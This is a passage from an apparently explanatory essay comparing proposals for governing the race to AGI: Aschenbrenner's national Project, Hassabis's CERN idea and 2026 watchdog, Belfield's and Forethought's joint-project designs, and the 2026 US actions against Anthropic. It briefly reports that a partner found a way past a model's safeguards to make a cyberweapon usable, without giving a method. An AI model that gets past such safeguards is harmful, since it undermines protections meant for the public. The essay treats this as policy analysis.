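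The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from most of Congress and even from the vice president, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed its designs to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner's next step is to bring in close allies, which could expose the project to the same kind of leak.

### The Quebec Agreement as a model for the alliance

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to make a pact on superintelligence, similar to the one Roosevelt and Churchill secretly made on the atomic bomb in Quebec in August 1943. The two leaders agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb, never to use it against each other, and to use it against anyone else only if both consented. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO's other democracies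 because of their industry. He hopes the allies would also restrain how the United States used its power.

Countries would join such a pact by consent, so this step isn't coercive. But what followed the 1943 agreement suggests that the restraint might not last. Britain's help mattered most before the United States had a bomb. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An ally that gave the Project its researchers and chips could end up in the same position once the Project had superintelligence. It would be safer if it kept control of something the Project still needed, as the Netherlands might with ASML's chipmaking machines.

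### Spending part of a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner wants the alliance to be about two years ahead so that it can use part of that lead to improve safety. It might delay a training run by six months at a critical moment, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend. A six-month delay would still leave it about 18 months ahead, whereas an alliance with only a two-month lead would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that nobody would delay in such a tight race.

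This resembles Amodei's idea of a lead as a buffer, except that a government would decide when to use it. Aschenbrenner doubts that competing companies could agree on a delay. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which the situation might change every week and officials would have to act on ambiguous data, as in a war.

Officials might be no more willing to wait than companies are. Aschenbrenner describes a case where safety tests are ambiguous and the Project is considering a three-month delay when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He says he isn't confident a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would probably do worse. It would help to decide in advance which test results require a delay, but he proposes no such rule.

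### Why he expects the lead to be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to prepare defenses. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, although an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops as a defender in prepared positions. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, stealth and sensors.

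He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of progress, the bottom of his range for the Gulf War. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

The comparison assumes that the leader can build weapons about as fast as its AI designs them. In 1991 the coalition already had its equipment and trained crews, and it had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, made the coalition's technology much more effective than it would have been against a skilled army. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve the production problem. The United States would then need a lead in manufacturing as well as in AI, and he concedes that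 China is better at building things.

He is also more confident than Amodei that a leader could defeat a nuclear power. He says better sensors would find its submarines, drones the size of mice would sabotage its missiles, and factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as a recent example of good defense, when Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through, and they could destroy three cities. A leader would have to do much better before it could ignore a nuclear threat.

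### Why he distrusts a treaty between equals

An agreement between the United States and China while they are roughly level would avoid much of this danger, but Aschenbrenner calls the idea fanciful. He notes that when the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side very little. If both had gone down to zero, a side that hid ten warheads would have had a monopoly. He thinks AI is more like the second case, because a secret crash program could give a cheater a lead of a few months, which might be decisive. Any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

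The strength of this argument depends on how fast AI is improving and how long cheating stays hidden. On METR's current trend, a secret head start of six months would let the cheater's AI handle tasks about three times as long as the other side's could. If research were going ten times as fast, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects during an intelligence explosion, six months would equal five years of ordinary progress. Catching the cheater within one month would cut that to ten months of progress, still a large lead. A treaty should therefore be much easier to keep before an intelligence explosion than during one.

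Aschenbrenner expects the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US electricity output, and nobody could hide that from inspectors. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting a government that secretly switched existing data centers from serving customers to training.

His own plan also needs inspectors, because other countries could start secret projects after the United States had won. The plan's advantage is that a dominant United States could still defeat a cheater it caught late, while a country that had been level with the cheater might not be able to.

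### The deal for the losing side

Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make commitments on safety, and accept limits on technology with both civilian and military uses. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence to attack them. Unlike Amodei's entente, this deal does not require a government to stop repressing its citizens, so the Chinese Communist Party would find it easier to accept. The deal would also leave in place a regime whose intentions Aschenbrenner distrusts.

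Sharing medicines and energy technology is an offer, but the promise of noninterference, like Amodei's promise that a rival need not fight a superior foe, contains a threat if it implies that the United States might otherwise interfere with other governments. Aschenbrenner more or less says so when he writes that adversaries will know "their only option is to come to the table".

China would also have to trust the United States to keep the deal. Suppose China thinks that if it refused, it would have a 30% chance of keeping its independence, by catching up or by sabotaging the Project. It should then accept only if it believes the United States is more than 30% likely to keep its word. As the American lead grows, refusing gets worse for China, so it becomes more willing to sign. But a larger lead also makes it easier for the United States to break its promise without being punished, and Chinese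 leaders would know that.

They would also know the precedents. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. The United States could make its promise more believable by letting China keep a way to retaliate if the promise were broken, such as a nuclear deterrent. But Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make that deterrent useless.

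### Enforcing the ban

Aschenbrenner's plan is most openly coercive about what follows victory. He wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he describes as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". The Project would have to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using their own superintelligence to hold the world hostage. It would also need tools to "shut down rogue superintelligences that come out of others' uncareful projects".

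The United States would do the coercing, perhaps with its allies' consent, and its targets would include states that never signed any agreement. Aschenbrenner does not specify the means. Sanctions might be enough against a small country that signed and then cheated. Shutting down a system in a country that refuses to cooperate would require sabotage or attack, which Schelling would call brute force. Many people would accept this as self-defense if the system were already out of human control, but the ban also covers careful projects that their owners still control, against which force is much harder to justify.

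Aschenbrenner says that this is the only path anyone has shown to work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has a good record. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American pressure is part of the reason. In the 1970s, for instance, the United States got South Korea to abandon a weapons program by putting the alliance between the two countries in doubt.

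However, the United States drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its main rival rather than imposing it. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, and neither superpower wanted more countries to have one. This is a precedent for two rivals restraining everybody else, but it gives little reason to think that one great power can make another disarm. Four of the nine nuclear states are also outside the treaty. The world has lived with those exceptions, but by Aschenbrenner's account even one hostile superintelligence might be too dangerous to allow.

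Iraq after 1991 is a closer precedent for disarmament after a decisive defeat. The UN Security Council required Iraq to destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection, with sanctions and occasional American air strikes as the penalty for obstruction. Iraq eliminated nearly all of them, but the United States did not believe it had and invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed. The United States had the overwhelming military advantage that Aschenbrenner admires, but still could not tell whether Iraq had complied.

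*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference from nuclear weapons is that a ban on superintelligence would get harder to enforce every year. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either still takes large, specialized plants. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls as methods improve. Suppose it halves every eight months and the first superintelligence needs a 100-gigawatt cluster. Ten years later, a cluster of about 3 megawatts, the size of a small data center, would be enough. Inspectors would have to search thousands of buildings instead of a few giant sites. The leader's own AI could help with searches and defense, so the ban might survive, but the United States would have to monitor other countries far more closely than nuclear inspectors do.

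### The incentive to strike first

Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the start, because each side will want to disable the other's data centers before they produce something like an impenetrable missile defense. (Some later plans would make this threat of sabotage a deliberate policy.) Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, and Aschenbrenner compares their location to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

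The deal with China is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attack, but it comes too late. Suppose Chinese leaders realize in January that they are losing, and American defenses become impenetrable in December. An offer in December would come after the 11 months when China has the most reason to attack. An offer in January would have to be more generous, because China could still hope to win or do serious damage, but it would probably be much better for the United States than a war.

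The United States could announce its terms early and hold them open, so that Chinese leaders knew losing the race would not mean losing power. It could do this even if one accepts the reply that it can't sensibly negotiate before it knows it will win, since it might give away an advantage it turns out to need. Aschenbrenner published rough terms in 2024, but no government has adopted them.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

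The US government has not merged the leading companies or started a national project to build superintelligence, though some people want it to. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees and notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for political control. Aschenbrenner expected the Project in 2027 or 2028, so it is not yet overdue by his forecast.

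| Aschenbrenner's forecast | The situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration alarms Washington | The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model did so in April |
| Leading companies merge "voluntarily" | They compete, and the Pentagon has tried to exclude one of them |
| Congress pays trillions for chips and power | Private investors and customers pay for most of it |
| The government controls the strongest models | It has blocked or delayed access to some of them |
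| Allies pool their work in a secret pact | A June order cut off all foreigners, allies included |

**The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.** The military wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, Lawfare reported. In court in May, the government argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that might cut off access because of its views on safety. Anthropic answered that it has no way to control its models once they run in classified systems, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting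 in court arguments* (2026).

Judges have disagreed, partly because Hegseth issued two designations under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, saying that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

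Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump delayed an early version of an executive order on AI because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on June 2. Under that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

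Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Commerce probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. No government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, and he thinks the legal basis was plausible but unclear.

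David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), called the method narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

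OpenAI also had to limit a release. On June 26 it confirmed that GPT-5.6 would at first go only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system despite the wording of the executive order. That seems right for June, when one developer had to withdraw its models and another had to restrict access, but a licensing system normally has published standards, and this one had none. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

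### Who would control the leader's advantage

Aschenbrenner was right that the US government would not leave the strongest AI entirely to its makers. The Commerce Department stopped a leading company from selling its best models with one letter, though it owned no part of the company. If a US company gained a decisive advantage, the government could probably prevent it from using that advantage openly.

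It is less clear that the government itself could use the advantage. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits, and when it did not get it, it punished the company and moved to stop using its products. The government also had no say in what Anthropic trained next. The June directive did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from using the models in their own research, the use that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. If a government controls only sales, a company's lead could therefore keep growing internally.

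In both cases the leading developer was the one coerced. Aschenbrenner imagined a state that gathers its best developers and coerces foreign rivals, but in 2026 the US government coerced one of its own best developers. For 19 days American customers had no access to two of the world's strongest models, while Chinese developers still had their own models. The order also made no exception for citizens of Britain, Japan or any other country that Aschenbrenner wants in the alliance, and it is hard to build a pact on shared AI if allies can lose access the same afternoon an order is issued.

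The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver use the term "securitization" for when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that people would otherwise reject. *Situational Awareness* does this throughout, saying that the free world's survival is at stake and that the United States "must win" the race. Critics worry that securitization makes cooperation look naive and lets officials avoid explaining themselves. These events bear on that second worry. Judge Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its national security concern, and the tests for covered models are secret.

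Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Aschenbrenner could also reply that the security state will get involved whatever anyone writes, so it should be prepared. The hurried letter of June 12 gives him some support. But a law with clear standards would also help an unprepared government, without requiring a race or a merger. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if Congress establishes a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to create one if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

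The Project would give the government far more power than it used in 2026, and Aschenbrenner relies on old institutions to limit that power. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the American military in check for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials.

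Aschenbrenner's own account of superintelligence weakens this argument. A perfectly obedient robot army would free an American president, as much as a dictator, from depending on generals who might refuse orders. Amodei has the same worry, that too few people would control such weapons. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find it hard to resist using this power, and says he hopes the country can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers.

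An AI company can still refuse the government, but it may be penalized. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case. If that court lets the designation stand, a company invited to join the Project "voluntarily" will have more reason to expect a penalty for refusing.

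## Pooling the last steps to AGI: Hassabis's CERN proposal and his 2026 watchdog

Demis Hassabis would rather nobody won the race to AGI alone. He co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts the structures of proteins. Aschenbrenner expects American companies to merge under one government, but Hassabis has long wanted scientists from many countries to take the last steps to AGI together instead of racing. In July 2026 he published a more modest plan, for an American watchdog that would test the strongest models and set rules for the race without ending it.

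### The research center and its inspectors

Hassabis's model for building AGI is CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators. According to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025), by April 2025 he was calling for a similar research center to build AGI and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to deal with unsafe projects elsewhere. He also spoke of a "technical UN", in which many countries would decide how to use the systems. OpenAI's leaders had suggested an inspection agency in 2023.

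Hassabis has not worked this out in detail. During the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international because nations would otherwise compete, but he had no specific plan for achieving this. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement that week. In April, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked what kept him up at night, and Hassabis named cooperation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI".

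If developers work together only on the final steps, they will compete until late in the process. Somebody would have to announce that the final steps had begun, and the leading developer would have a reason to say they hadn't. Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. AI might outperform people at most economically valuable work (the Charter's definition of AGI) or do most AI research itself before it passed that test. A center that waited for Hassabis's final steps might open in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

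In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said, and described his dream of the best minds taking the final steps to AGI together, including philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he conceded that a pause by one company, one nation or even the West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) includes the exchange and a comment by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give when nobody expects all the rivals to agree.

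The same concession applies to the research center. If only Western developers pooled their work, Chinese developers could carry on with theirs. Hassabis can't commit his own company either, since Google owns the computers he needs. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. Ten years later, as Perrigo points out, Google had dropped the promise and was selling its AI to armed forces. Hassabis defended the change partly by saying that the world had become much more dangerous. A company could give the same reason for staying out of a joint project.

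### The watchdog he proposed in July 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that by the spring of 2026 Hassabis considered getting AGI "safely over the line" much more important than the commercial race, but expected it to be "very hard" in the current geopolitical climate. That July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a watchdog that the United States could start on its own. The table combines this manifesto with details from his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

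| Feature | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches set scores on benchmarks, which the watchdog chooses and regularly updates |
| Review | Up to 30 days before release |
| Tests | Cyber and biological threats, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Penalty for refusing | None at first; later, no deployment in the US market |
| Money | Mostly from the industry |
| Board | A majority of independent members, with others from industry, government and open-source AI |
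| Foreign and open models | The same rules, if they are at the frontier |
| Exemptions | All models below the threshold, such as those from startups and universities |
| Emergencies | The watchdog could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers |

Hassabis models his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, even though it is called self-regulatory. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and hears appeals. Hassabis's watchdog would start without such powers and get them once its tests had proved "effective and robust". The US government would then use the law to compel developers to comply.

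The review takes place before release, so like the government's control over sales in June, it wouldn't stop a company from keeping its best model to itself and using it to build the next one. Requiring approval before large training runs would catch this earlier, but the manifesto doesn't propose that.

The power to slow development would be broader, but Hassabis gives it only part of one sentence. He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need, or how it would end. The word "coordinating" suggests that the companies would agree to it. But once the watchdog could keep a model off the American market, it could also pressure a company that refused to slow down.

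Chinese developers would have to pass the same tests to sell frontier models in the United States, which would mean handing over an unreleased model to an American body that works with US national laboratories. Many would probably give up the American market instead. The watchdog would have little control over open-weight models, because even if the government forbade American companies to host them, anyone could still download them from abroad. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months open models might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

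ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would listen to an American standards body. Hassabis calls his plan a starting point for shared international standards. That fits what he said in January about minimum standards, because countries can copy a test that already works more easily than they can negotiate a new one. The slowdown fits less well, because one that binds only companies in the American market is close to what he described in January as no use.

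### From a federal watchdog to an industry body

Hassabis wanted the watchdog running by the end of 2026. He had briefed the Trump administration for months and called the response "very positive". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after he published the manifesto that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which the Treasury Secretary had helped develop. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that both had already called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June.

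The Council on Foreign Relations essay, by two former government AI officials and a digital policy expert, accepts the FINRA model but finds several gaps. It compares companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It therefore proposes that the work of defining "safe" be funded only from outside the industry, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept the body as the judge of international standards, which makes it a weaker starting point than Hassabis hopes.

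In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had just accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

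By the end of the month, the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had at first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or in early 2027.

Without government oversight, the plan loses most of its strength. A private body can't keep Meta's models off the market if Meta ignores it, or order its own members to stay. It also has less protection from competition law if it coordinates a slowdown, because FINRA's protection comes largely from the agency that supervises it. The body could still develop good tests that a government later makes compulsory, and Hassabis always intended to start with voluntary reviews. But he expected the government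 to be involved from the beginning, and the companies now have to persuade it to join.

### Why CERN and the IAEA could not stop a rival

The 2026 manifesto does not mention CERN. Hassabis has not renounced the joint center, but the watchdog is no substitute for it because the companies would still be competing. It is also doubtful that a center modeled on CERN could end the competition.

European governments set up CERN in 1954 to rebuild their science after the war. Chatham House says CERN's main function is to provide the very expensive machines that particle physics needs. Member states pay for them roughly in proportion to national income. The founding convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

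CERN has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere. The Soviet Union and its allies opened their own institute at Dubna in 1956, and the United States ran a competing accelerator near Chicago until 2011. These rival laboratories did no harm, because a second laboratory that finds the same particle only confirms the discovery, whereas a second AGI project could cause a catastrophe that the first had avoided. An AGI center would also have to guard its results, while CERN has to publish them. Despite this openness, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

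The IAEA has some power over projects it doesn't run, because states have accepted inspections by treaty. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.

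The IAEA can't force countries to comply, but its board can report them to the Security Council. It reported Iran in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. It reported North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China let inspectors in by choice. An exact copy for AI would exempt these two countries, which have the most advanced AI projects, from mandatory inspections. Either could also veto Security Council measures against itself.

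A joint project therefore prevents rival projects only if someone forbids them. In the earlier example, ten developers each had an invented 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all ten merge into one project with the same 5% risk, the total risk falls from 40% to 5%. If six merge and four stay out, five projects remain, and the risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, most of which comes from the four holdouts. Hassabis presumably meant his IAEA-like body to deal with holdouts, but he has not said what it could do to a country that refused inspection.

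### What a monopoly on AGI would require

Two detailed designs for a joint project address that question, and both start with the United States and its allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a project that includes China "neither feasible nor desirable" because the risk of theft is too high. He sees the closest precedent for an allied project in the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and got access in tiers. He concedes that the F-35 program is notorious for delays and overspending.

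Belfield would make the project exclusive by controlling who can buy chips. Manufacturers would sell their newest AI chips to the joint project first and eventually only to it, for a set period. When the next generation arrived, the project would pass the older chips on to licensed companies. Private developers could join the project, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own. He says this would not amount to "banning" them.

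That is true of the developers, but Nvidia would be unlikely to turn away its best customers unless a government forced it to. Having the newest chips would also not be enough. If a new chip is twice as fast as the last one, a company with twice as many old chips has the same computing power. The project would also need a limit on the total number of chips a rival could collect.

In Belfield's design, an international agency would also certify each country's AI regulation, and a country without certification could not import advanced chips. Exporters would register each chip and record who was responsible for it. A chip's location could be checked by how quickly it responded to a coded signal. Chips could also require regular permission to keep running, so that smuggled chips would slow down or stop.

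Belfield thinks this could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three producers, while each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. But he assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power, and says the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved enough to change that.

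The research organization Forethought relies more directly on law. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. At the rate training runs have been growing, that increase equals 8 to 20 months of progress. The project could use some of this lead to pause at dangerous moments.

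Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, includes a draft treaty. Under the treaty, members could not train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably respected the same limit and did not attack members. In return they would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other nonmembers out of AI-related trade.

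The two designs coerce different parties. Member governments would compel their own companies to stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries outside it would face both offers and threats. A share of the profits is an offer, but the loss of existing trade is a threat on Nozick's baseline, because it would leave a country worse off than it had reason to expect. The threat would grow over time, because "AI-related" trade might eventually mean nearly all trade. Neither design specifies what would happen if a large country accepted the losses and kept training frontier models. China could do so, and has had practice working without the best American chips since 2022.

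### Limits on the strongest member

A monopoly creates a new danger because whoever controls the project faces no rivals. Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the shares and most of the control, since it doubts Washington would accept less. A simple majority would decide ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

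The requirement for six founders could be the only restraint on the United States. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would have no votes. If they bought all of that, and non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. Forethought's draft treaty omits the founders' requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

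The other founders would also have physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the project's data centers. The project would encrypt its models so that using them required six founders to combine their parts of the key. One way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which makes the key the constant term of a random polynomial of degree five and gives each of the nine founders one point on its curve. Anyone with six points can work out the polynomial and therefore the key, but someone with only five learns nothing about the key.

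This protects a model in storage better than one in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so once six founders had agreed to start, the American half of the data centers could hold a usable copy. The shutdown switches are supposed to cover that case, but a government planning to seize the project would try to disable them first. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

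Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and the allies to have little more than the right to complain or leave. He still judges an allied project better than private companies or a purely national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but he ranks it last on feasibility. Like Aschenbrenner's Project, a joint project would have no competitor to notice its mistakes.

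Forethought's author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note, partly because a software-only intelligence explosion now seems likely to be milder than the author had thought, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. If both are right, a monopoly on AGI would give one group a great deal of power to solve a problem that was becoming less serious anyway.

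### China's organization in Shanghai

China has proposed pooling AI in another way, by sharing finished technology rather than building AGI together. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a monopoly and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would offer training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

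Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, although the organization is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania were among the countries that signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in early August the organization had eight members beyond the original 29 but was still settling its leadership and governance.

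China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organization's aim as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops safely and fairly. That aim involves no coercion and would not stop members or outsiders from building AGI. The organization could still make a monopoly harder to enforce. If Washington and its allies cut founding members such as Brazil and Indonesia out of AI-related trade, those countries could turn to Chinese models, which are only a few months behind. Hassabis hopes an American watchdog will lead to one set of international standards, but China can now promote its own through the organization.

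### The time it would take

A joint project might arrive too late. Scientists began campaigning for a European laboratory in 1949, CERN opened in 1954, and its first large accelerator started up in 1959. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may need years or decades. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*.

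Forethought proposes copying Intelsat, an American-led organization for communications satellites. A small group of countries signed interim terms in August 1964, and the first satellite was in orbit by April 1965. The final terms, which gave the United States a smaller share of the votes, took effect in 1973. Forethought would likewise start with a small group under interim terms, then negotiate the final ones within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

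Intelsat shows that a few willing countries can move quickly, but it never had to keep others out. The Soviet Union founded a rival satellite organization in 1971, and Intelsat could not have prevented it. Leaving the final terms for later is also riskier with AGI. The United States had reason to compromise over satellites because it needed other countries to build ground stations and buy the service, but five years after AGI it might not need its partners for anything.

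### Why a leader would join

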